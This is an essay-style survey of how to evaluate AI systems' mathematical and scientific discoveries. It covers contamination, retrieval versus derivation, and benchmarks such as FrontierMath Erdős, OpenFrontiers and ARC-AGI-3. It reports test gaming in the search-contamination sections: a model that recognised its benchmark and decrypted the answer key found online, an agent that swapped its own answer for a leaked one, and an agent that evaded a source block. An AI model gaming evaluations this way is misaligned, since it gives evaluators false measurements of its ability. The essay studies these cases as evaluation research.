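In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities lacks scientific controls. His objections concern unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination.

People announce successes but usually not failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The announcements could look identical whether a model solved 10 problems out of 20 or 10 out of 4,000.

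Knowing the number of attempts isn't always enough to calculate a meaningful success rate. Jiang and colleagues point out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for the Gemini study, because eight of the 13 solutions already existed and an unknown number of the 700 problems were not really open. Counting only the five apparently new solutions gives a rate of about 0.7%, but the 700 still includes problems that were not open.

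OpenAI's October 2026 collection of 722 manuscripts, which came from about 4,000 attempted problems, has a similar weakness. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. OpenAI soon withdrew three because of a shared sign error. It had also selected and combined the model's outputs, so Jiang and colleagues warn against calculating a success rate from the collection. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) likewise treats its own survey of AI-assisted papers as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of solved problems.

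Announcements often omit the cost and the number of attempts per problem. They may also omit how much people helped. The amount of human help can be unclear even when the work happens in public. At first, people on Bloom's website thought the final proof of problem 728 relied on a human observation, but Barreto explained that it didn't.

The contamination objection matters most for distinguishing lookup from discovery. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) develops Tao's remark about degrees of contamination into a spectrum. At one end, the training text contains the full solution and the model reproduces it. Toward the other end, the model applies or combines known results in ways that can count as real research.

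The Erdős episodes cover most of this range. Problem 339 required only retrieval, and problem 750 needed one easy step beyond published work. The proof of 728 adapted known methods to a case that nobody seems to have worked out. The unit distance proof also used known theorems, but in a combination that good mathematicians had missed for decades. It is therefore much further along the range, though nobody can measure precisely how much further.

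### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their test in response to Tao's criticisms. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that Erdős problems had already become a central but informal benchmark of AI's mathematical ability. Bloom had criticized this use of his website because the problems vary widely. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques.

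For the new test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

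A separate program checked that every submission proved exactly the conjecture Bloom had approved, since a model might otherwise redefine a term to make the statement trivial. The choice of statement matters too. In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team had reported that its AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. Most of the others were parts or variants of a problem.

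In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 during the main run, but this cost $405, so the result did not count toward the score. The problem, which dates from 1931, is how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

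Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings. Counting the main run, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, and the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three. For 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, 172 attempts produced no solution. The extra attempts don't count toward the benchmark score, and it is unclear how much that score would rise with more computing.

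This design deals with most of Tao's objections, because it makes public how many problems each model failed to solve and what the attempts cost, and nobody could steer the models toward an answer. The scores may still underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean. It may also have to reprove standard results missing from Lean's library. A model that scores zero may still be capable of new mathematics. Claude Fable 5 scored zero, but Anthropic's Levent Alpöge said he had used it to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

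### Why an open problem does not measure how new the ideas are

If a problem really is open, a model cannot have copied a complete solution from its training text. A forgotten solution is less likely for the 68 problems Bloom selected than for the obscure problems of the previous winter, because most of the 68 have received much attention for decades.

The repeated attempts provide a little more evidence against copying. If GPT-6 Astra had been reproducing an unknown paper, it would probably have given the same argument every time. After a brief look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its four proofs of problem 126 used three different arguments, and that its six disproofs of problem 74 also used three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, which could be because the model copied them or because the problem has one natural solution.

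None of this shows how original the ideas were. The models could read hundreds of thousands of papers during the test, so they had plenty of known techniques to combine. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

The length of a proof is not a reliable guide either. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, which says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points. (A tree is a connected graph with no loops.) The case k = 3 is easy: if there are more than n/2 edges, two of them must share a point, and those two edges form the only tree with three points.

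GPT-6 Astra's proof for every k is short. For a graph with n points and m edges, it goes through every possible ordering of the points and adds up the number of points that share an edge with the first one. The total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge counts whenever one of its two ends comes first, and the other n − 1 points can then come in any order. The main step shows that this total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain the tree. Dividing both expressions by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

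Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest techniques in this part of mathematics, and once someone has suggested these lists, most of the calculation is routine. But in more than 60 years, the many mathematicians who worked on the conjecture had proved only special cases. One could reasonably call the proof a familiar technique or a new idea. On Gowers's scale, it might need only a short hint, though one that was very hard to think of.

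Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five. The problem concerns how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a particular smaller graph, and mathematicians had already proved many special cases. Lean has verified the proof, but Bloom expects it will take time to work out how much of it comes from that earlier work.

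## Solving the same problems with and without the web

Once somebody has published a solution to an open problem, researchers can give a model the problem with and without access to that solution and see how much the access matters. *OpenFrontiers* did this in October 2026 with 40 mathematics problems that people or AI systems had solved earlier in the year. It is the most direct measurement so far of how often models retrieve solutions rather than derive them. Researchers had previously tried to prevent retrieval by writing questions that a search engine could not answer.

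### Google-proof questions

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues created GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the whole web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the 198 hardest questions.

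The people from outside the field were in effect an internet-only group. If they could not find an answer in half an hour of searching, a model that supplies it gives them something new. But this is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out. Specialists could answer most of the questions, so the necessary knowledge was probably in the training text, in a form that outsiders could not find or did not understand. A question also stops being Google-proof once somebody posts it online with its answer.

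### Answers found online during a test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined what three Perplexity search agents retrieved while taking GPQA and two other tests. For 1% to 4% of the questions, depending on the test and agent, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the copy. With Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points.

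The share can be much higher for older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an agent retrieved the answers to about a quarter of the questions in one medical test that exam-preparation sites had copied widely. On most of the six tests they studied, the agent was right at least 95% of the time once it had found the answer.

A model may also search for the answer key on purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably taking a test called BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them, according to The Decoder.

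A model that finds an answer online may have been able to solve the problem without it. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it identified 11 BrowseComp problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It removed the leaks and reran the problems, and the agents still got eight right. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A model can answer from memory even with search switched off. BrowseComp is supposed to require long web searches, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without tools. To tell whether a model derived a solution, remembered it or looked it up, researchers need problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training, and they need to compare attempts with and without access to those solutions.

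### How the OpenFrontiers test works

All 40 problems were public research questions before somebody solved them in 2026. They include the unit distance conjecture and Erdős problem 571. The model receives each problem as a statement in Lean and must return a complete Lean proof. For yes-or-no questions, the model must also choose the answer, but a correct answer without a proof gets no credit, since a guess would be right half the time. Two independent programs must both accept each proof.

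Each attempt lasts up to three hours. The model works on an isolated computer with Lean, a library of standard mathematical results, and Python. The researchers removed lines from the problem files that might reveal whether a problem had been solved. They then ran every problem under three conditions:

- In the closed-book condition, the model cannot search for anything.
- In the older-literature condition, it can search research papers, Wikipedia and a question site for mathematicians, but only as they stood before January 6, 2026, a week before the earliest solution. Search engines index the current text of a page, so the software checks each result against the version from that time.
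- In the live-web condition, it can search everything, and the software records each address it visits. By then, 34 of the 40 problems had a public Lean proof.

The older-literature condition is the most useful addition, because comparing results with and without the web cannot show whether a model benefited from finding the solution or just from having good reference material. Han and colleagues had tried something similar by limiting searches to pages from before a test's release, but they relied on a search company's dates, which are sometimes missing.

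The test covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and four Chinese models. Each model had one attempt at each problem in each condition. The researchers ran the whole test twice. In one version, an attempt ended when the model stopped working on the problem. In the other, the software showed the model how much time was left and had it continue.

### What the live web added

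The models generally did better when the software made them continue. In that version, they solved the following numbers of problems out of 40:

| Model | Closed-book | Older literature | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

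GPT-6.1 Sol solved 20 more problems with the live web than without search. With the older literature, it solved only five. If it had mainly needed background reading, the older literature should have closed some of that gap, so the live web almost certainly supplied the solutions themselves.

The records of visited pages support this. Across both versions of the test, the seven models made 560 attempts in each condition. Of these, 28 attempts succeeded closed-book, 25 with the older literature and 181 with the live web. In 167 of the 181 successes with the live web, the model had fetched a page that the researchers identified as a source of the solution, and the page often contained a Lean proof the model could adapt.

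Erdős problem 152 is a clear example. In a Sidon set, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The ten sums, counting each number added to itself, are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Of these, 12 and 14 are isolated, meaning that the numbers just before and after each are not sums. The problem is whether large Sidon sets must have many isolated sums. A Google DeepMind agent had already solved it, and its Lean proof had been public since April. None of the 28 attempts without the live web succeeded, compared with 11 of the 14 with it. All 11 had first fetched the problem's page or discussion thread, which links to the proof.

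The figure of 167 slightly overstates how often the models needed a published solution, because models could also solve some of those problems closed-book, just as Claude got eight of the 11 BrowseComp problems right without the leaks. But even if all 28 closed-book successes would have happened again with the live web, 153 of the 181 live-web successes would still be on problems that the models did not solve closed-book. In 14 of the 181, the model fetched no known source. Some of these may be real derivations, or the models may have found solutions on pages that the researchers had missed.

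Finding a computer-checkable proof and fitting it to the exact statement is useful to a mathematician who needs one, but it is easier access to a proof already on record. Without the closed-book result, a score of 27 out of 40 on research problems from 2026 would look like evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol can do most of what mathematicians and AI systems achieved that year.

The researchers also included ten problems that they believed were still open. No model solved any that lacked a published solution, but three live-web attempts produced proofs that both checkers accepted and that could easily have been mistaken for discoveries.

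### Why the older literature did not help

One explanation is that the models already had the published facts they needed. The hard part may have been seeing which known theorems applied, as with the unit distance proof. A search engine is little help with that, because a person or a model has to know what to search for.

The models had also learned much of the older literature in training, so a search may often have returned material they could already use without it. This explanation leaves more hope for search, which could still help with a specialized result that the model never learned. The test cannot separate the two explanations, and with so few successes in either condition, it could easily have missed a small benefit from search.

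Searching can even lower accuracy when the answer is not in the documents. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answers. On average, the models got 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they could not search. They mostly searched for their own guesses, and when they found no support, they did not reliably return to an answer that had been right. The questions were about obscure facts, so the effect may be much smaller in mathematics. Still, it could explain why GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly worse with the older literature than without it.

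A larger test had the same result. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not raise the models' scores on a random sample of 100 conjectures.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked models questions that had been answered by 268 expert reviews of medical evidence, all published after the models' training data ended. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the review's conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 with no tools and 0.382 with the open web. When the software blocked the review itself and anything published later, the score fell to 0.297, so access to the older literature added little. One would expect that literature to matter more in medicine, because reasoning cannot replace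 the results of clinical trials.

The original studies were still available to the model, at least in principle. When Jung and colleagues read 20 records of agents at work, they found errors of synthesis in 18, such as overstating weak evidence or making up the size of an effect, and errors in finding or choosing sources in only six. The blocking was imperfect and may also have removed some legitimate pages. One model got around it by using a memorized identification number to request a review from another database, a route the researchers then closed. Still, the result matches the one in mathematics, where the web also helped mainly when it contained the finished answer.

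### Whose solutions count as rediscoveries

A model that succeeds closed-book may have learned the solution in training rather than rediscovered it. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 problems, and OpenAI's systems did so for 21 of them. OpenAI could have trained a later model on those solutions before publishing them, and outsiders could not tell from the publication dates. *OpenFrontiers* therefore also reports a stricter score for each model, which excludes problems that the same developer's AI had solved and problems whose solutions were public by the time the model's training data ended.

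For GPT-6.1 Sol, the first rule removes 21 problems. Four of the remaining 19 had solutions from before July, when the model's training data ended, which leaves 15. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 30 left, because Anthropic's systems had solved only two of the problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has only five left. Its developer had not published an end date for the training data, so the researchers used the release date, September 10, by which time most of the solutions were out. This cutoff is probably too strict, since training data usually end some time before release.

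The main finding holds after these exclusions. GPT-6.1 Sol solved four of its 15 problems closed-book, three with the older literature and 12 with the live web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved three of its 30 problems closed-book, three with the older literature and 18 with the live web.

However, the stricter scores are a poor way to compare models. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions account for 44 of the 53 successes without the live web. All three remain on both lists, so a model that solved only those would score 20% on OpenAI's list and 10% on Anthropic's. With DeepSeek's five problems, each success adds 20 percentage points.

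GPT-6.1 Sol showed no sign of benefiting from OpenAI's earlier solutions. It solved 12% of the excluded problems closed-book (three of 25), compared with 27% of the others. This is weak evidence, because the excluded problems were probably harder.

The rule will leave fewer problems for testing as AI solves more of them. The 40 come from a set of 110 problems solved in 2026. AI supplied the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 solved in the first half of the year, and for 41 of the 76 solved from July to September. If that continues, the developers with the strongest models will have the fewest problems left for testing those models.

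### Why the closed-book scores are a lower bound

The closed-book scores were low partly because the models stopped working early. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could end an attempt itself, it typically stopped after about 20 seconds of the three hours, and it solved no problems. GPT-6.1 Sol typically stopped after three minutes and solved two. When the software had them continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four and GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven. The models were the same, so this gain came from elicitation. Even then, most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's closed-book attempts ended early because it kept repeating that no progress was possible.

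Stopping early also reduced the live-web scores. With the live web, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved six problems when it could stop at will and 24 when the software made it continue. The difference between conditions is therefore better evidence than any single score, although it also depends on how long the models work.

Having to write every proof in Lean also lowers the scores, as in FrontierMath Erdős. With one attempt per problem, chance matters a good deal. For example, GLM-5.3 solved two problems closed-book when it could stop when it chose, and none when it had to continue.

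Success also depends on which problems researchers choose and how much they spend. In Adamczewski's test, models solved 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%) with a budget of $50 per attempt. With $200, the best model solved 44% of the sample of 100. Most of those conjectures had probably received little attention before, whereas *OpenFrontiers* chose mainly important problems. Of the 21 it rated most important, the models solved only one without the live web, and only once.

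Three hours was too little time for some of these problems. One of the 40 is the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI solved it with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, which is up to 880,000 agent-hours. A model's failure to repeat that in three hours shows very little about what such a system can derive.

The test also left out the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and all of Anthropic's Claude Fable models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's most intelligent model and lists GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of its price. In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra had already solved at least two of the 40 problems, Erdős problems 1 and 571, without internet access.

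## Tests on material a model cannot have seen

A closed-book test cannot rule out that a model learned the answer in training. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, avoid this problem by training a model, talkie, only on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. If talkie works out something that people first discovered in 1936, it can't have remembered the answer, provided no later text got into the training data.

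### Can a model from 1930 learn to program?

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, which dates from the 1990s. They showed each model a few Python functions as examples, gave it 100 attempts at each exercise in a standard set, and measured the share of exercises it solved at least once (pass@100). For comparison, they gave the same test to models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code.

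The old-text models did much worse, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f" and "y" wraps around to "d". The model correctly wrote the decoder by copying the encoder and changing "+ 5" to "- 5".

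Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, but with 100 attempts it could easily have succeeded by luck. A model that copied the encoder and had a 1% chance of making that one change on each attempt would have a 63% chance of solving the exercise at least once.

Sloan (2026) points out in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a smart person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, while talkie can't really do it. But the person would presumably practice for weeks, and talkie had only a few examples. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm gave talkie more practice by training it further on 100,000 records of software-repair work. It then fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, or 4.5%. A web-trained twin fixed 5.75% after the same training. Talkie's results ranged from 16 to 23 fixes per run, so the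 twin's lead is small compared with the variation between runs.

By the end of the course, talkie had seen plenty of Python, so this result doesn't measure what it can work out unaided. It suggests that starting with no exposure to code was a fairly small handicap once the model had enough examples, at least at a performance level where both models failed about 95% of the time.

### Surprise and leaked facts

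The twin has as many parameters as talkie and used the same amount of computing in training. It did better on standard tests on average, but the two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic, and removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closed about half of the overall gap. The researchers suspect that bad scans explain part of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

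Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Each extra bit of surprise halves the probability the model assigns to the text, so an increase of 0.1 bits per character makes a 100-character description about a thousand times less likely. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The researchers hope to use such measurements to study forecasting, but a description of a moon landing could be surprising because the model did not predict the event or because the word "astronaut" was not in its training data.

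The rise also doesn't prove that the training text was free of later material. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when asked whether a second world war was coming, it answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*. Evidently, a model can contain leaked facts that don't affect every answer.

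Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leakage by asking several such models about events before and after their cutoffs. The table shows the share of events for which each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
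| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures for events after the models' cutoffs are only partial evidence that the training data didn't cover them. Most of these models also recalled little about events before their cutoffs, so they could easily have been trained on text about a later event without being able to recall it.

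Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to a cataloging problem. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 passed the filter. One leaked answer was about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

How much a leak matters depends on the test. A few stray passages about the United Nations won't teach a model Python, but a single footnote explaining a scientific theory could ruin a test of whether the model can discover it.

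### Could a model have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of that kind. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider success proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

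*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are quickly mastering how to deduce a theory from its assumptions but lack the ability to invent the assumptions, as Einstein did. Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, thinks a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. One of these assumptions was that a person in a closed elevator cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by imagining the physical sensation of falling. Newton's theory fit almost every measurement at the time, so a system that learns by correcting its errors would have had few errors to learn from.

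If Zahavy is right about where the difficulty lies, a cutoff of 1911 is too late. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A model trained on everything in print by 1911 could have read this assumption and would only have to develop it into general relativity. That would still be extraordinary, since it took Einstein several more years, but testing whether a model could come up with the assumption itself would require text from before 1907. The text would also have to include German and other languages, because much of the relevant physics and mathematics wasn't in English. Talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English.

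An examiner can also give away the main idea of general relativity by asking the model what would follow if gravity and acceleration were the same. On the scale Gowers proposed for mathematical proofs, every such hint shortens the search, so the prompts would need as much scrutiny as the answer.

A failure by talkie would show very little. The model might lack the ability to form new theories, but it might also be too small or have learned too little physics from badly scanned journals. Researchers could check whether talkie can solve problems using the physics in its training text, and whether its web-trained twin can solve comparably difficult problems that are new to it. If either model fails its check, the 1911 cutoff does not explain talkie's failure on relativity. A success would be much more informative, even from a small model, as long as the researchers could rule out a leak.

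Larger models of this kind are possible, but only up to a point. Levine and colleagues planned to finish one in the summer of 2026 at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the ones that settled open mathematical problems in 2026, so even the best model trained on old text might fail to discover something that a current model could have discovered.

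Easier targets than relativity may therefore be more useful for now. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying, but report no attempts at any of them. A series of increasingly difficult inventions would show gradual progress, which a single test on relativity cannot.

Researchers can also withhold one concept instead of a century of text. *Nothing from Something* (2026) did this with zero, using small models based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Models first trained on ordinary language learned zero faster than models that were not. The paper raises the possibility that they drew on words like "nothing". If so, removing every 0 from a model's arithmetic training data does not remove the idea of zero, and the same could be true of a scientific idea that is close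 in meaning to ordinary words.

### Changing a familiar problem

A much cheaper test is to give an ordinary model a familiar problem, altered so that the remembered answer is wrong. Changing the names in a word problem should make no difference, changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method, and changing the rules changes both.

Arithmetic in base 9 is a standard example. A column carries over when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 46 + 35, the right column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so it gives a 2 and a carry of 1. The left column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic will answer 81. The problem has to involve a carry, because otherwise the answer is the same in both bases, as with 12 + 34 = 46.

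Wu, Qiu and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), along with others such as chess with some pieces' starting squares swapped. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school word problems, which lowered scores somewhat. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, though the strongest models lost much less. For example, if a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, models often subtracted the five.

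Such drops show that the original scores overstated how general the skill was, but not that the model was only reciting. Suppose a model gets every sum right in base 10 and 40% right in base 9. It can't have got that 40% by repeating base-10 answers, since those are wrong whenever the base-9 sum has a carry, and a lucky guess at a two-digit sum is unlikely. People who have used base 10 all their lives also make more mistakes in base 9.

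A drop in accuracy may not involve memorized answers at all. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and had an AI model rewrite 2,048 examples as if they came from before 1800. Baking cookies, for instance, might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025, and from 48% to 41% for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. But TypewriterLM improved from 36% to 40%, GPT-1900 improved by about as much, and talkie stayed about the same. The rewritten scenes were evidently no harder in themselves, but the modern models had seldom seen their style, which could lower accuracy even if those models had not memorized the originals.

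OpenAI collected GPT-2 XL's training text before the test came out, so the model's seven-point drop can't be due to memorized test answers. That text may still include some of the web articles the test draws on. An altered test therefore needs a control, such as models for which the altered version is the familiar one.

Changing the number base of a sum is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models of 2026, because a model that can run code can do the conversion with a short program. More ambitious tests disguise a whole discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate well-known scientific advances as puzzles without their technical terms and ask a model to reconstruct the solution. This prevents a model from answering as soon as it sees a familiar name, but the model may still recognize the idea behind the puzzle, which is in its training text.

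### ARC-AGI-3

Another approach is to invent problems that are not based on familiar ones. The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 with puzzles made of colored squares, in which the solver had to infer a rule from a few examples. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and then reach it. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects and movement, and people can solve all of them. The organizers set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom they did not select for skill at puzzles.

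The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people, because a program could win some games just by trying everything. When the test came out in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The organizers read 160 of their games and found that the models often identified the immediate effect of an action but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

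GPT-6 Astra then came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, under the standard conditions, in which the model could carry forward only its own notes. When OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed the record of long games, it scored 99.9% and the cost fell to about $19,000. The difference reflects how well each setup drew out the model's abilities. With the OpenAI software, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, so remembering what it had already worked out seems to have mattered much more than thinking longer about each move.

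Changes in scoring may explain a little of the rise from below 1%. The organizers originally compared models with the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they later switched to more typical human play because the old standard rewarded luck. But Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so its success does not depend on lenient scoring.

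Its notes also suggest that it worked out the rules as it played. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of several moving parts and wrote out the order in which to extend and shorten them. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving guards as it encountered them.

The main dispute is over whether models should train on similar puzzles before the test. OpenAI used three-quarters of the first ARC-AGI test's public practice puzzles to train the version of o3 that did well on that test in 2024. One defense is that the practice set exists for this purpose and the scored puzzles are different. Another is that people also come to ARC-AGI-3 after years of playing with toys and video games. The objection is that the test is supposed to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar, and training on thousands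 of similar puzzles makes them familiar. Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, so a developer could train a model on many imitations of them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this, because its training data are private.

Scores on the public games deserve the most suspicion, because anyone can study those games while building a system to play them. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on them in July 2026 for $2,986. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% come from a semi-private set that the organizers do not publish. Practice on similar games could have taught Astra useful habits, such as testing each control once, but probably not the solutions.

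The low scores at launch are the best evidence that practice matters. Models had made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 and still scored almost nothing on its successor, so what they had learned from grid puzzles did not transfer to games. But the games also require exploration and memory over many turns, which the grid puzzles did not, and models have since become much better at long tasks of every kind. Both practice and general improvement probably contributed to Astra's score.

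One could measure the effect of practice by altering the games in the same way as the sums. If swapping the controls or reversing a rule added many more actions to Astra's play than to people's, the model would be relying on familiar patterns. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

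## Discoveries whose originality is disputed

Researchers can control what information a model has when they test it on old text or invented games, but when a company announces a discovery that another scientist recognizes as their own unpublished work, someone has to work out afterward what information the system had. This happened twice in September 2026, with an Anthropic search of DNA databases and OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. A milder case involving a Google system arose in 2025.

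Arguments about originality tend to mix up four questions: whether the result was correct, whether it was new to the world, whether the system had access to earlier work, and whether that work contained the decisive step, the idea that made the rest possible. For example, a system may have had access to an earlier paper that didn't help, or may have reached an old result without access to the earlier work.

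### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language models that divide the work of proposing, judging and ranking hypotheses. When Google asked José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, to test the system, his team chose a question they had already answered in the laboratory, according to the university's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

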